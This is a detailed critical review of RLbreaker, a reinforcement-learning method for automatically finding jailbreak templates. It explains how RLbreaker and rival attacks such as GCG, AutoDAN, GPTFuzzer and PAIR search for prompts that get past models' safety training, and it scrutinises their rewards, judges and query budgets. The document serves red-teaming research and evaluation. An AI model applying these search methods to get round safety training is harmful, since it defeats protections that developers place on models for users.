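# RLbreaker: a reinforcement-learning method for finding jailbreak prompts

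## Automated jailbreak search and the case for guiding it

RLbreaker is a program that searches for jailbreaks, prompts that get a safety-trained language model to answer a request it would normally refuse. Researchers began to publish automated attacks of this kind in 2023. RLbreaker differs from the most similar attacks mainly in using a small neural network, the agent, to choose the next kind of change to a prompt, rather than choosing at random. The agent learns by reinforcement learning, which means it tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that earned more. *When LLM Meets DRL* (Chen, Nie and colleagues, 2024) presented the attack in the main track of NeurIPS 2024, a large machine-learning conference ("DRL" stands for deep reinforcement learning). Xuan Chen and Xiangyu Zhang were at Purdue University, and Yuzhou Nie and Wenbo Guo were at the University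 of California, Santa Barbara.

The authors describe the attack as a tool for model developers, who could scan a model for blind spots and then train it to refuse the prompts that got through. They published the code, which can generate new jailbreak prompts, but they share their own prompts only for research and only with people who have a confirmed academic email address.

Chen and colleagues assume a black-box attack, in which the attacker can send prompts to the model under attack (the target model) and read its replies, but cannot see its weights, the probabilities it assigns to words, or how its developer trained it. Anyone with an account on a commercial chatbot is in roughly this position. Each prompt consists of a harmful question, Q, and a template, which is the text wrapped around it. The template typically describes a scenario and includes a slot for Q. RLbreaker rewrites the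 template and leaves Q unchanged.

Finding a jailbreak then becomes a search problem. For each question q, the attacker wants the template

m* = argmax over m in M of K(q, u), where u = f(E(m, q)).

Here M is the set of all possible templates, E inserts the question q into the template, f is the target model and u is its response. K measures whether u contains a correct answer to q. This is stricter than checking that the target didn't refuse, because Chen and colleagues also count a harmful response on a different subject as a failure. The formula doesn't specify how to compute K. In training, they approximate it by comparing the response with a reference answer from a model without safety training. *TrailBlazer* (2026), a later attack, builds its own method on the same formulation.

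The problem is hard because M is enormous and each check of K requires a query to the target. *RL-JACK* (Chen, Nie and colleagues, 2024), a June 2024 preprint with the same first author, points out that ten tokens (the word fragments a model reads) from a vocabulary of 60,000 allow 60,000¹⁰ combinations, about 6 × 10⁴⁷. RL-JACK is a related method whose agent picks among ten jailbreaking strategies and starts from the bare question instead of a ready-made template.

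### How the earlier attacks search

GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) leaves the question unchanged and adds a suffix of tokens after it. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, search for the suffix that makes the model most likely to begin its response by agreeing and restating the request, in the hope that it will then carry on. They minimize the loss −log p(opening | question + suffix). At each step, the program computes the gradient of this loss at every position in the suffix to estimate roughly how much each possible token swap would help. It shortlists the most promising swaps, runs the model on a random batch of them, and keeps the swap with the lowest loss. Computing the gradient requires the model's weights, so GCG cannot optimize directly against a closed model. Zou and colleagues attacked closed models using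 suffixes they had optimized on open ones.

GCG's suffixes are usually gibberish, so a filter that rejects improbable text stops them. *AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) searches for prompts that read like ordinary language, using a genetic algorithm, a search procedure modelled on natural selection. It begins with one handwritten jailbreak prompt, which a language model rewords into a population of variants. Each variant's fitness is the log-probability that the target model assigns to an agreeing opening, the same measure that GCG uses. The fittest prompts pass into the next generation unchanged. To fill the remaining places, the program picks parents at random, favouring fitter ones, swaps sentences between them and has the language model reword some of the offspring. It also scores each word by the average fitness of the prompts it occurs in, and uses high-scoring words to replace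 their near-synonyms elsewhere. AutoDAN needs no gradients, but its fitness measure requires the target's token probabilities, so Chen and colleagues class it as "gray-box".

GPTFuzzer needs only the target's replies. In *GPTFUZZER*, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2023) adapted fuzzing, a software-testing technique that feeds a program altered inputs until something breaks. GPTFuzzer starts with a pool of 77 handwritten templates. In each round it picks a template and applies one of five mutators, which are fixed kinds of rewriting such as shortening a template or merging two. A helper model (ChatGPT in the paper) does the rewriting. GPTFuzzer then inserts the question into the new template and sends it to the target, and a small classifier fine-tuned on hand-labelled responses judges the reply. GPTFuzzer adds successful templates to the pool and discards the rest. RLbreaker reuses the five mutators.

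GPTFuzzer uses past results to choose templates from the pool. It arranges them in a family tree, with each new template under the one it came from, and uses a variant of Monte Carlo tree search to pick among them. The search tracks how well each branch has performed and picks the better ones more often, but reserves some tries for neglected branches. When Yu and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the best template they found worked on 60% of 100 questions, compared with 37% for the best template found with random selection.

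PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), introduced by Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, has a helper model write the entire prompt instead of using mutators. The target replies, a judge scores the exchange, and the helper model uses the prompt, reply and score to write its next attempt. PAIR is also a black-box attack. It often needed fewer than twenty queries for a jailbreak, while the GCG runs Chao and colleagues compared it with used about 256,000 per request. In their standard setting, PAIR runs 30 conversations in parallel, each with at most three attempts, for a maximum of 90 queries. It succeeded on 88% of requests with Vicuna-13B, an open model with weak safety training, but on only 4% with Llama-2-7B.

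### The complaint about random mutation

Chen and colleagues divide search methods into guided and stochastic. Guided search uses a rule to decide where to go next, and their standard example is following a gradient. Stochastic search explores a region at random and moves on according to what it finds. They include genetic methods in this second group, among them AutoDAN and GPTFuzzer. A black-box attacker has no gradient to follow, so by their account earlier black-box attacks relied on chance, particularly by picking mutators at random.

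Chen and colleagues argue that choosing mutators at random wastes queries. Suppose that only one of the five mutators would improve a given template. A program that picks among them with equal odds needs five tries on average to find it, and each miss uses a call to the helper model and another to the target. An agent that had learned to recognize such templates could choose the right mutator on the first try. Chen and colleagues also argue that PAIR's helper model, which works from its conversation so far, is poor at planning a series of refinements. However, PAIR's standard setting allows only three attempts per conversation, which leaves few refinements to plan.

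GPTFuzzer stores feedback in its pool, and the gap between 37% and 60% measures how much that feedback helps. Only its choice of mutator, made after it has a template, is random. Chen and colleagues therefore go too far, at least for GPTFuzzer, when they write that genetic attacks cannot make effective use of "prior knowledge or feedback" after picking a mutator.

Another test by Yu and colleagues suggests that an agent might gain something by learning to choose mutators. They restricted GPTFuzzer to one mutator at a time, again on Llama-2-7B-Chat, and the best template's success rate ranged from 23% with shortening alone to 47% with merging alone. With all five mutators, it was the 60% already mentioned. The mutators are therefore not interchangeable, but always using the strongest one would do worse than using the mixture. An agent would have to learn which mutator suits which template,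 or at least learn a better mixture. These are single figures for one target model, so they cannot settle how large the gain might be.

### The grid example

To show that guided search wins in principle, Chen and colleagues offer a calculation about a toy problem. One cell in an n × n grid holds the target, and the searcher has to find it. Their guided searcher visits the cells one by one, and in the worst case the target sits in the last cell, after n² visits. Their stochastic searcher guesses a cell at random every time. The chance that it has found the target within m guesses is

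P = 1 − (1 − 1/n²)^m.

A random guesser needs about 3n² visits to have a 95% chance of finding the target in an n-by-n grid. In a ten-by-ten grid, that is 299 visits, while a systematic sweep needs at most 100. Chen and colleagues conclude that stochastic search takes at least three times as many visits as the sweep.

The arithmetic is right, but the word "guided" is misleading. A searcher that goes through the cells in a fixed order has no information about where the target is, and nothing it finds along the way changes where it goes next. It beats the guesser only because it never visits a cell twice. Visiting the hundred cells in random order without repeats would have the same worst case of 100 visits.

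The factor of three depends partly on the measure, since the calculation compares the sweep's worst case with the number of visits the guesser needs for a 95% chance of success. On average, with the target equally likely to be anywhere, the sweep takes 50.5 visits and the guesser 100, a ratio of about two. Chen and colleagues also note that the guesser's visits grow with the square of the grid's side, and infer that stochastic search must be extremely inefficient in a space as large as that of jailbreak prompts. But the sweep's visits grow at the same rate, so the same reasoning would make the sweep extremely inefficient too.

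The paper's illustration of the problem shows a different search from the one in its calculation. In the illustration, the guided searcher moves from the bottom left corner towards the target in the top right, following a fixed direction such as a gradient might supply. Such guidance would greatly shorten the search. On a ten-by-ten grid the walk takes 18 moves, nine across and nine up, and the number of moves grows in proportion to the grid's side length, n. But this assumes that the searcher knows which way to go, and whether an agent can learn anything like a direction for jailbreak templates is the point in dispute.

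The guesser also doesn't fairly represent the attacks that Chen and colleagues want to beat, because it uses no information from earlier guesses. AutoDAN carries its fittest prompts over from one generation to the next, and GPTFuzzer returns to the branches that have produced successes. Both concentrate their search near prompts that have worked, which neither searcher on the grid can do.

The calculation establishes only one advantage, never checking the same place twice, and this matters little for templates. There are so many possible templates that a program would rarely repeat one, and the helper model adds more variety. Yu and colleagues deliberately sample its output, so the same mutator applied to the same template gives a different text each time.

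RL-JACK contains the same proof with "deterministic" in place of "guided". That label fits even less well, because the RL-JACK agent assigns probabilities to its ten strategies and samples one. Training can change those probabilities. Whether this finds more jailbreaks than choosing uniformly at random depends on properties of language models that no grid includes, namely how much the best mutator varies from one template to the next and whether the reward is informative enough for an agent to learn the pattern.

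Only an experiment that isolates the agent can answer that. It should replace the trained agent with a random draw and keep the mutators, starting templates, helper model and number of queries the same. *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs*, a 2026 conference paper that examines the parts of this kind of attack separately, says that why it succeeds is not fully understood. The paper traces most of the success to two features: dense rewards, meaning a graded score after every step, and longer episodes, meaning more rewrites per attempt. Longer episodes would also help a random picker, so the number of queries needs particular care.

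## How the agent chooses and learns prompt changes

RLbreaker's agent only chooses which of five mutators the helper model should apply to the current template. Chen and colleagues decided against an agent that writes the prompt token by token, because it would have to choose from the whole vocabulary at every step. With only five options, a small network can learn to choose from a limited number of tries. Each mutator can still change a template a lot, because a language model does the rewriting.

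The *rephrase* mutator rewords sentences but keeps their meaning, *shorten* condenses long sentences, and *expand* adds sentences at the beginning. *Generate similar* produces a template in the same style with different content, and *crossover* combines two templates.

### One training episode

The program picks a starting template and inserts a question, Q, from the training set. A pretrained network called a text encoder then turns the prompt into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. This embedding is the state, the only information the agent receives. Chen and colleagues left the target's reply out of the state because replies are long and would add to the computation.

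The agent, a small feedforward network, turns the embedding into five probabilities. Suppose they are 0.30 for "rephrase", 0.25 for "crossover", 0.20 for "generate similar", 0.15 for "shorten" and 0.10 for "expand". The program samples from them and draws "shorten". The helper model shortens the template, the program inserts Q and sends the completed prompt to the target, and the target replies.

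The program then compares the reply, u, with the reference answer, û, which a model without safety training has written in advance. The same encoder, Φ, embeds both texts, and the reward is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings:

r = Φ(u) · Φ(û) / (‖Φ(u)‖ ‖Φ(û)‖).

A value of 1 means that the embeddings point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are at right angles. The episode ends when the reward passes 0.7 or after five steps. With invented rewards, it might go like this:

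| Step | Mutator drawn | Reward | Total reward from this step on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shorten | 0.58 | 1.96 |
| 2 | Crossover | 0.64 | 1.38 |
| 3 | Expand | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The third reward passes 0.7, so the program stops working on that question. It runs several questions this way, stores every step, and then updates the agent.

### The update rule

The update uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move the agent's probabilities. For each stored step, let ρ be the probability that the updated agent gives to the chosen mutator, divided by the probability that the old agent gave it. PPO maximizes the average of

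min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A).

A is the advantage, which normally measures how much better an action turned out than expected. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2 and the old agent chose crossover with probability 0.25, the objective stops improving once the new agent's probability of choosing it reaches 0.30, however well crossover did.

PPO usually computes the advantage as R − V. R is the return, the sum of rewards from that step on, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ. V is a second network's prediction of R. Subtracting V is meant to make the updates less noisy. Chen and colleagues drop V and set A = R, arguing that an approximate V would harm the agent instead of reducing the noise. Their evidence is a pair of training curves on Vicuna-7b, where the mean reward was higher and steadier without V.

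That support is thin because it comes from one weakly defended target, and the curves show the reward rather than the share of successful attacks. *TrailBlazer*, by Sung-Hoon Yoon and colleagues, does train a value network, and the network's prediction error fell and then levelled off. This suggests that V can be learned to some extent in this setting, although TrailBlazer's agent has a richer state.

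Dropping V also means that every action has a positive advantage, since the similarity scores are positive in practice. Every update therefore pushes the policy towards the actions the agent just took, and a bad action becomes less likely only when updates raise the probability of better ones more. In the example above, shorten led to the worst reply but gets a weight of 1.96, while expand, which ended in success, gets 0.74. This is mainly because shorten came first and had more rewards ahead of it. A value network could correct for this if its input showed how much of the episode remained, but RLbreaker's state doesn't include the step number.

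### Why an early success earns less

A more serious consequence of the equations as published is that an agent can earn more reward by failing repeatedly than by succeeding immediately. Chen and colleagues train the agent to maximize total reward, but every step earns some reward and success ends the episode. An agent that fails five times with a similarity of 0.6 each time collects 3.0, while one that succeeds on its first step with a similarity of 0.75 collects 0.75.

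Discounting hardly helps. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, the five failures are still worth 2.94, and the immediate success would be worth more only if γ were below about 0.2. Taken literally, the objective favours replies that stay just under the threshold until the last step, when crossing it no longer forfeits later rewards. However, the agent has no way of knowing which step is the last.

One standard remedy is to add a bonus for success that is large enough to outweigh the lost rewards. Another is to subtract 1 from every reward, so that each extra step lowers the total reward. The criticism applies to the published equations, and an implementation that included either remedy could avoid the problem.

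Montaser Mohammedalamen and colleagues tried both in *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs*, using their own version of the attack. The bonus made no measurable difference, and subtracting 1 made results worse. However, they say their episodes run for a fixed number of steps. If so, success doesn't cut off later rewards, and their tests can't show how much the flaw matters in the original design.

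### Testing on new questions

Testing uses the trained agent and the templates that the helper model wrote during training. For each new question, the program takes a stored template, and the agent picks mutators for up to five steps. After every reply, GPT-4 decides whether the attack has succeeded, and the search stops if it has. If all five steps fail, the program starts again from another stored template, up to a fixed limit.

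Chen and colleagues use GPT-4 only in testing because calling it throughout training would cost too much. Testing therefore needs no reference answers, and it uses a different measure of success from the one the agent learns from.

Even the lowest limit, 200 templates, would permit 1,000 rewrites for a single question. A separate cap of 10,000 queries to the target covers training and testing together, which allows at most about 32 queries per test question on average. A success rate from this procedure is therefore the share of questions for which at least one of many attempts worked.

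GPT-4 both stops the search and supplies the final score, so a single mistaken "yes" ends the search and is counted as a success. The chance of such a mistake grows with the number of attempts. The formal goal of the attack is a correct answer to the question, but the judging instruction covers only whether the reply promotes harm or gives dangerous instructions in response to the request, not whether it is accurate.

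### What the similarity score misses

Chen and colleagues chose similarity because simpler measures don't test whether a reply is on topic. A keyword check looks only for refusal phrases, and a harmful-content detector can flag a reply unrelated to the question. Comparing the reply with a real answer should avoid both problems.

The paper's results show that a reply with high similarity is often not a successful jailbreak. On Llama2-70b-chat, the replies to PAIR's attacks had an average similarity of 0.7007, which is above the threshold that ends a training episode, but GPT-4 judged only 0.94% of the attacks successful. Since nearly all of the replies were failures, the average failed reply must have scored about 0.70. PAIR ranked second of the six attacks on this model by similarity but last by GPT-4's judgment.

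On Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, replies to RLbreaker's prompts had a lower average similarity than replies to AutoDAN's (0.748 against 0.774), but GPT-4 judged 100% of RLbreaker's attacks successful, compared with 67.5% of AutoDAN's.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge false negatives, because a target may answer the question properly in a way that differs from the reference answer. That could explain the results on Mixtral, but PAIR's results on Llama2-70b-chat have the opposite problem, false positives, since the similarity is high even though the attacks failed.

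These figures are averages over different attacks. Training only needs better replies to a given question to score higher than worse ones most of the time, and the averages don't rule that out. But they are evidence against treating a score of 0.7 as a sign of success.

Mohammedalamen and colleagues describe a run that shows how the score can mislead within a single question, in this case a request about teaching children to use firearms. A flat refusal scored 0.35, and a later reply that still failed scored 0.78. The reply they present as a successful jailbreak scored 0.93, and the part they print is mostly advice to check local laws, store guns safely and find a qualified instructor. It closely matches the reference answer but seems mostly harmless.

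The reference answers can also be faulty. Mohammedalamen and colleagues warn that a model without safety training sometimes refuses too, in which case the target earns a high reward by refusing. Chen and colleagues tested this on Llama2-7b-chat by replacing some of the reference answers with a stock refusal. Judged success fell from 74.1% to 72.5% with 10% replaced, and to 71.3% with 20%. (The caption to these results gives the percentages as the share of answers still available, but the text describes them as missing, and the direction of the results fits the text.)

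The reward favored the wrong responses for one question in five, yet the success rate barely changed. The RLbreaker paper concludes that the agent learns well enough from the remaining questions. That may be right, but the same result would appear if training the agent contributed little and most of the success came from the templates, the mutators and the repeated attempts.

### Evidence that the learning matters

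To tell these explanations apart, Chen and colleagues replaced parts of RLbreaker one at a time. The full attack succeeds on 74.1% of questions with Llama2-7b-chat and 36.9% with GPT-3.5-turbo. They tried an agent that picks mutators at random, a language model (Vicuna-13b) that picks them, a keyword reward instead of a similarity reward, and an agent that adds tokens to the question one by one. All four did worse on both models, and the token-level agent scored zero on both. Chen and colleagues plot the other results in a bar chart and call the drop from removing the trained agent "notable", but they don't give its size in the text.

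The random agent is the most important comparison, but the paper doesn't specify which templates it started from. RLbreaker starts its tests from templates collected during training. Chen and colleagues say that the random agent needed no training, so they applied it directly to the test questions. The comparison is fair if the random agent used RLbreaker's templates, but if it started from the original handwritten ones, the difference in results combines the effect of the collected templates with the effect of the agent's learned choices.

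The language-model agent differs from RLbreaker in more than how it chooses mutators. It starts from the bare question instead of a template, and its instructions mention five editing options in one place and ten in another. Both the bare question and the ten options match RL-JACK. It also receives the target's replies and a history of earlier attempts, which RLbreaker's agent does not. Its poor results are therefore weak evidence about whether a trained network chooses mutators better than a language model could.

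The keyword reward can mark successful attacks as failures, because replies to RLbreaker's prompts often contain a refusal as well as an answer. On Vicuna-7b, GPT-4 judged every attack successful, but only 32.5% passed the keyword check. This is a good reason not to train on keywords, though it doesn't show that similarity is a good reward.

The main text gives similarity as the token-level agent's reward, but the appendix gives keyword matching. If the appendix is right, the comparison with this agent changed the reward as well as the actions.

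None of these experiments included a control without an attack. Mohammedalamen and colleagues added one in May 2026 by sending unchanged harmful requests to four small open models. They repeated the experiment with five random seeds and also compared a graded reward, based on the similarity itself, with a binary reward given only when similarity exceeds 0.7.

| Target | Unmodified requests | Graded reward | Binary reward |
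|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13.8% | 36.8% | 32.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.0% | 35.2% | 31.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.3% | 46.4% | 63.1% |
| Tiny-aya-global | 38.8% | 49.4% | 59.2% |

The attack raised the success rate on all four models, by as much as 47 percentage points on Qwen3-4B. On Llama-3.2-3B the gain is small, and the 95% confidence interval for the success rate of unmodified requests extends up to 33.7%. Neither reward was best on all four models, which weakens the paper's general conclusion that graded rewards are a main driver of success, at least for models without added safeguards.

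These percentages are not comparable with GPT-4's judgments. Mohammedalamen and colleagues avoid language-model judges, which they consider unreliable on adversarial text. They count a success when similarity is at least 0.7 and the reply contains no refusal words. This test has the faults of both measures, since an on-topic reply can pass without being harmful and a real answer can fail because it follows a refusal. The agent also trains on almost the same measure, according to the binary reward formula in the appendix, which may help explain its lead on two of the models.

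The study is also somewhat unclear about which agent it tested. In the main text, the agent receives an embedding of the template, as in RLbreaker, but in the appendix it receives an embedding of the target's reply.

Even without these problems, the control would show only that the whole attack does better than asking directly. That gain combines the effects of handwritten templates, rewriting, repeated attempts and the agent's choices, and the study has no group with randomly chosen mutators to compare with the agent's choices.

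### An agent without memory

Yoon and colleagues criticize RLbreaker's agent for being memoryless. Its state contains the current prompt but no information about the target's response. After a failed attempt, the agent can't distinguish a flat refusal from a reply that came close to succeeding, and it has no record of the mutators it has already tried. Chen and colleagues argue that the reward accounts for the quality of the reply. But the reward affects the agent only through training updates, so the agent can't use it during an attack.

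RLbreaker sends each rewritten prompt on its own, so the target's reply depends only on that prompt. Memory could still help the agent, because an embedding is only a compressed summary of a prompt, and the target's last reaction could reveal something the summary leaves out.

Yoon and colleagues kept RLbreaker's five mutators and similarity reward, but added a record of recent steps to the state. For each step, the record holds the prompt's embedding, the mutator, the reward and four features of the reply, such as whether it was a refusal. A second version adds attention, a mechanism that learns how much weight to give each past step. On 156 held-out AdvBench questions, the success rate against Llama 3.2-11B rose from 37.2% with RLbreaker to 60.3% with the plain record and 95.5% with attention.

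This is strong evidence that RLbreaker's state omits useful information, but remembering a long sequence may not be what matters. Success reached 65.4% even when the record held only the latest step, which left no earlier steps for attention to weigh. Much of the improvement may therefore come from giving the agent the result of its last attempt. The record also includes the reward, which depends on a reference answer. If Yoon and colleagues compute the reward the same way during testing, their agent needs a reference answer for every test question, while RLbreaker's does not. They also don't report how much the results vary across repeated runs.

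In a small experiment for *Automated Red Teaming using Reinforcement Learning*, a Stanford course project, Villalta, Lopez and Correa trained an agent modelled on TrailBlazer's against Qwen2.5-1.5B. In episodes of up to five turns, the agent succeeded 60.0% of the time, compared with 43.3% for choosing mutators at random. Without the attention-weighted history, the trained agent succeeded 46.7% of the time. The learned choices appear to have helped only when the agent had a record of earlier turns.

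With 30 test episodes, though, those percentages amount to 18, 13 and 14 successes, and differences of that size could easily be chance. Unlike in RLbreaker, the agent trained on a safety classifier's verdicts instead of similarity, and the target saw recent turns of the conversation. Still, the result raises the possibility that an agent with no memory, like RLbreaker's, chooses mutators little better than a random draw.

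## Reported results against GCG, AutoDAN and GPTFuzzer

Chen and colleagues compared RLbreaker with GCG, AutoDAN, GPTFuzzer, PAIR and an attack called Cipher, which writes the harmful question in a simple letter-shift code. The questions came from AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests published with GCG. A random 40% served for training and the other 60% for testing. Only RLbreaker and GPTFuzzer have a training phase, so the other attacks ran directly on the test questions. (60% of 520 is 312, but the success rates all fit multiples of 1/320, so the test set was probably slightly larger.)

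The six target models were two versions of Vicuna, two of Llama 2, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct and GPT-3.5-turbo, the only commercial one. For each, the paper reports four measures of success:

- the share of replies that contain none of about 30 refusal phrases
- the average similarity to a reference answer
- the share of replies that a harmful-content detector flags
- GPT-Judge, the share of questions for which GPT-4 rules the attack successful

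Chen and colleagues rely mainly on similarity and GPT-Judge. They took the instructions for GPT-4 from an earlier attack paper, in which GPT-4's verdicts agreed with human annotators better than other measures did.

### The scores

By GPT-Judge, RLbreaker came first on all six models.

| Target | RLbreaker | GCG | AutoDAN | GPTFuzzer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7b | 100.0% | 85.9% | 73.4% | 71.6% |
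| Vicuna-13b | 91.3% | 69.4% | 80.3% | 80.9% |
| Llama2-7b-chat | 74.1% | 50.3% | 45.9% | 45.0% |
| Llama2-70b-chat | 52.5% | 6.6% | 14.7% | 15.0% |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 100.0% | 11.9% | 67.5% | 56.9% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 36.9% | not run | not run | 10.3% |

RLbreaker's lead is smallest on GPT-3.5-turbo, where Cipher reached 30.0% with only three tries per question. The table has no GCG or AutoDAN results for this model because it is closed, but GCG could have been a strong rival. In 2023, Zou and colleagues tried GCG suffixes from open models on GPT-3.5. One suffix worked on 47.4% of 388 AdvBench requests, and at least one of several worked on 86.6%. They used an early version of the model and judged replies differently, so GCG might not have beaten RLbreaker in the later test.

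Chen and colleagues also report results for the 50 test questions that a toxicity classifier scored highest. They call these the most harmful questions, but the classifier detects features such as insults, obscenity and threats, so a politely worded request for something dangerous could score low. On Llama2-70b-chat, RLbreaker succeeded on 40% of these questions, and the next best attack, Cipher, succeeded on 12%. On Llama2-7b-chat, RLbreaker led GCG and GPTFuzzer by only three questions, and on GPT-3.5-turbo it led Cipher by two.

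RLbreaker took 381 to 792 minutes per target, about as long as GPTFuzzer, while PAIR took 160 to 366 minutes. GCG took up to 2,037 minutes, but it ran on different software from the black-box attacks, so its times are not directly comparable.

On Vicuna-7b, RLbreaker took an average of 3.0 seconds for each question it solved. In each attempt, the helper model rewrites the prompt, the target replies and GPT-4 judges the reply, so most of these questions probably took only one or two attempts. The agent makes few choices in so few attempts, which suggests that RLbreaker's success on this target came mostly from the templates saved from training.

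### How the ranking depends on the measure

RLbreaker's lead depends heavily on using GPT-4 as the judge. These are the results for Vicuna-7b, along with the test that each attack uses to decide when to stop searching:

| Attack | No refusal keywords | Flagged by detector | GPT-Judge | Search stops on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLbreaker | 32.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% | GPT-4 |
| GCG | 79.7% | 87.5% | 85.9% | Keywords |
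| AutoDAN | 95.6% | 78.1% | 73.4% | Keywords |
| GPTFuzzer | 92.2% | 100.0% | 71.6% | Detector |

RLbreaker ranks last of the six attacks on this model when success is measured by refusal keywords, and it doesn't rank first on any of the other models. Chen and colleagues explain that replies to its successful prompts often contain a refusal because its templates tend to set up a scene with two characters, one who refuses and one who answers. The keyword list also includes ordinary words such as "illegal", so a full answer with a warning that uses one of them would also be counted as a failure.

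This explanation is plausible, but the stopping rules also matter. AutoDAN keeps searching until a reply contains no refusal keywords, so it has an advantage when success is measured by the absence of those keywords. GPTFuzzer has the same advantage when success is measured by its own detector, and RLbreaker has it when success is measured by GPT-4.

RLbreaker and GPTFuzzer have nearly equal detector scores on several models. On Llama2-70b-chat, the detector flags 79.2% of RLbreaker's replies and 78.8% of GPTFuzzer's, but the two attacks' scores differ by 37.5 percentage points when GPT-4 judges the replies. On Mixtral, GPTFuzzer's detector score is 100% and RLbreaker's is 90.3%, which contradicts the paper's claim that RLbreaker has the highest detector score on every model.

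Chen and colleagues have good reason to distrust the detector, which flagged a reply that promised harmful material but didn't contain any. GPT-4 may well be the best of the four measures, but they don't report any human check of its judgments on replies to RLbreaker's prompts, so its accuracy on this unusual kind of text is unknown.

Other judges also give conflicting results for these attacks. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on 50 AdvBench requests and scored the results with refusal keywords, a trained classifier and a language model, Qwen3-30B. On Vicuna-7B, AutoDAN's success rate was 100% by keywords, 4% by the classifier and 64% by Qwen3. Its rate was higher than those of GCG and PAIR by keywords and Qwen3, but lower than both by the classifier. The study didn't include RLbreaker or check the judges against independent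 human labels, so it can't show which judge was right.

### Whether the rivals had a fair chance

Chen and colleagues tested far fewer candidate suffixes in their GCG runs than Zou and colleagues did in the original ones, which tested 512 at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in total. On the three smaller models, Chen and colleagues tested eight at each of 1,000 steps, or 8,000 in total. On Llama2-70b-chat and Mixtral, they tested four at each of 500 steps, or 2,000 in total, and compressed the models' weights to 4 bits to save memory.

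This may not have lowered GCG's success rates much on the small models. Zou and colleagues reported rates of 99% on Vicuna-7B and 56% on Llama-2-7B using a separate suffix for each request, compared with 85.9% and 50.3% in the RLbreaker paper, though the judges and questions differed. However, their single suffix trained on 25 requests at once did much better on Llama-2-7B, working on 84% of new requests.

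The objection is more serious for the two large models, where GCG scored 6.6% and 11.9%. Chen and colleagues suspect that GCG struggles there because the search space is large. But the two Llama 2 models share a vocabulary, so a suffix of a given length has the same number of possible versions on both. GCG's score fell from 50.3% on the smaller Llama 2 model to 6.6% on the larger one, where the search was a quarter of the size and the weights were compressed. The larger model may also be harder to attack, but the experiment can't separate these causes.

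GPTFuzzer used Llama2-7b-chat to rewrite templates, while RLbreaker used a stronger helper model, GPT-3.5-turbo. Chen and colleagues also ran RLbreaker with Llama2-7b-chat as its helper, against two targets, and report that the results changed little. Its lead over GPTFuzzer on those targets therefore probably doesn't come from the better helper. The test doesn't show how much GPTFuzzer would gain from GPT-3.5-turbo, though, and the original GPTFuzzer experiments used ChatGPT.

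The stopping rule also favoured RLbreaker, since GPT-4 both ended its search and supplied the final score. Chen and colleagues addressed this by giving every attack the same rule on Llama2-7b-chat:

| Attack | Own stopping rule | GPT-4 stopping rule |
|---|---|---|
| RLbreaker | 74.1% | 74.1% |
| GCG | 50.3% | 57.8% |
| AutoDAN | 45.9% | 48.4% |
| GPTFuzzer | 45.0% | 46.9% |
| Cipher | 33.1% | 34.4% |
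| PAIR | 31.9% | 32.2% |

RLbreaker's lead over GCG shrinks from 24 points to 16, and its lead over GPTFuzzer hardly changes. This is the paper's best evidence that RLbreaker's advantage isn't due only to the stopping rule. But it covers only one target, and the attacks still didn't get the same number of attempts.

### How many attempts each attack got

The cap of 10,000 target queries per attack seems inconsistent with the number of saved templates that Chen and colleagues let RLbreaker try. On Llama2-70b-chat and GPT-3.5-turbo, it could try up to 1,000 templates per question, with five rewrites of each. Two questions on which every attempt failed would use all 10,000 queries, and RLbreaker failed on about 200 questions on GPT-3.5-turbo.

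The run times suggest that the cap was enforced and that the search ended long before it reached 1,000 templates. The whole run on GPT-3.5-turbo took 682 minutes, or about four seconds per query if it made 10,000 queries. Making 5,000 attempts on each of 200 failed questions in that time would have required about 25 queries per second.

Attacks under a shared cap can also use different numbers of queries. PAIR's settings allowed at most 15 attempts per question, or about 4,800 over the whole test set, while Cipher's three tries per question come to fewer than 1,000. GCG tested thousands of candidates for a single question, so the cap can't have included those. *Fair ASR* (2026), a paper on comparing black-box attacks under equal budgets, describes unequal budgets as a common problem. An attack with a larger budget may have a higher success rate only because it had more access to the target.

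Extra attempts can greatly raise an attack's success rate. Nguyen and colleagues note that if each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, 90 attempts succeed about 60% of the time. They also found that two attacks on Vicuna swapped rank when the attempt limits changed. An attack that rewords the request scored 64% with up to 25 attempts, while one that wraps it in layers of fiction scored 32% with a single attempt. When both had at most five attempts, the rewording attack scored 16% and the fiction attack 66%. The rewording attack was also cut from five starting points to one, so the number of attempts may not explain the whole reversal.

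Repeating a request can work even without a jailbreak. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unmodified requests to Llama 2-7B-Chat 100 times each. With Qwen3 as the judge, 50% of the requests got at least one successful reply, though an informal manual check put the figure at about 42%. A single try had produced no successes under the same judge. RLbreaker's 74.1% on the same model comes from a different judge and fewer queries per question, so the difference between the two figures doesn't measure how much RLbreaker adds. A fair test of RLbreaker would include unmodified requests with the same number of tries. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) now reports each attack's success rate alongside the rate for unmodified requests.

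The judge's mistakes also add up over repeated attempts. If GPT-4 wrongly accepted 1.4% of failed replies, about 36% of questions would count as successes after 32 attempts (roughly the average that the cap allows), even with no real jailbreaks. That is almost exactly RLbreaker's score on GPT-3.5-turbo. The true error rate is unknown, but one result suggests that it was lower, at least for some attacks. If GPT-4 often made such mistakes, using it as the stopping rule should have raised GPTFuzzer's score by more than two points.

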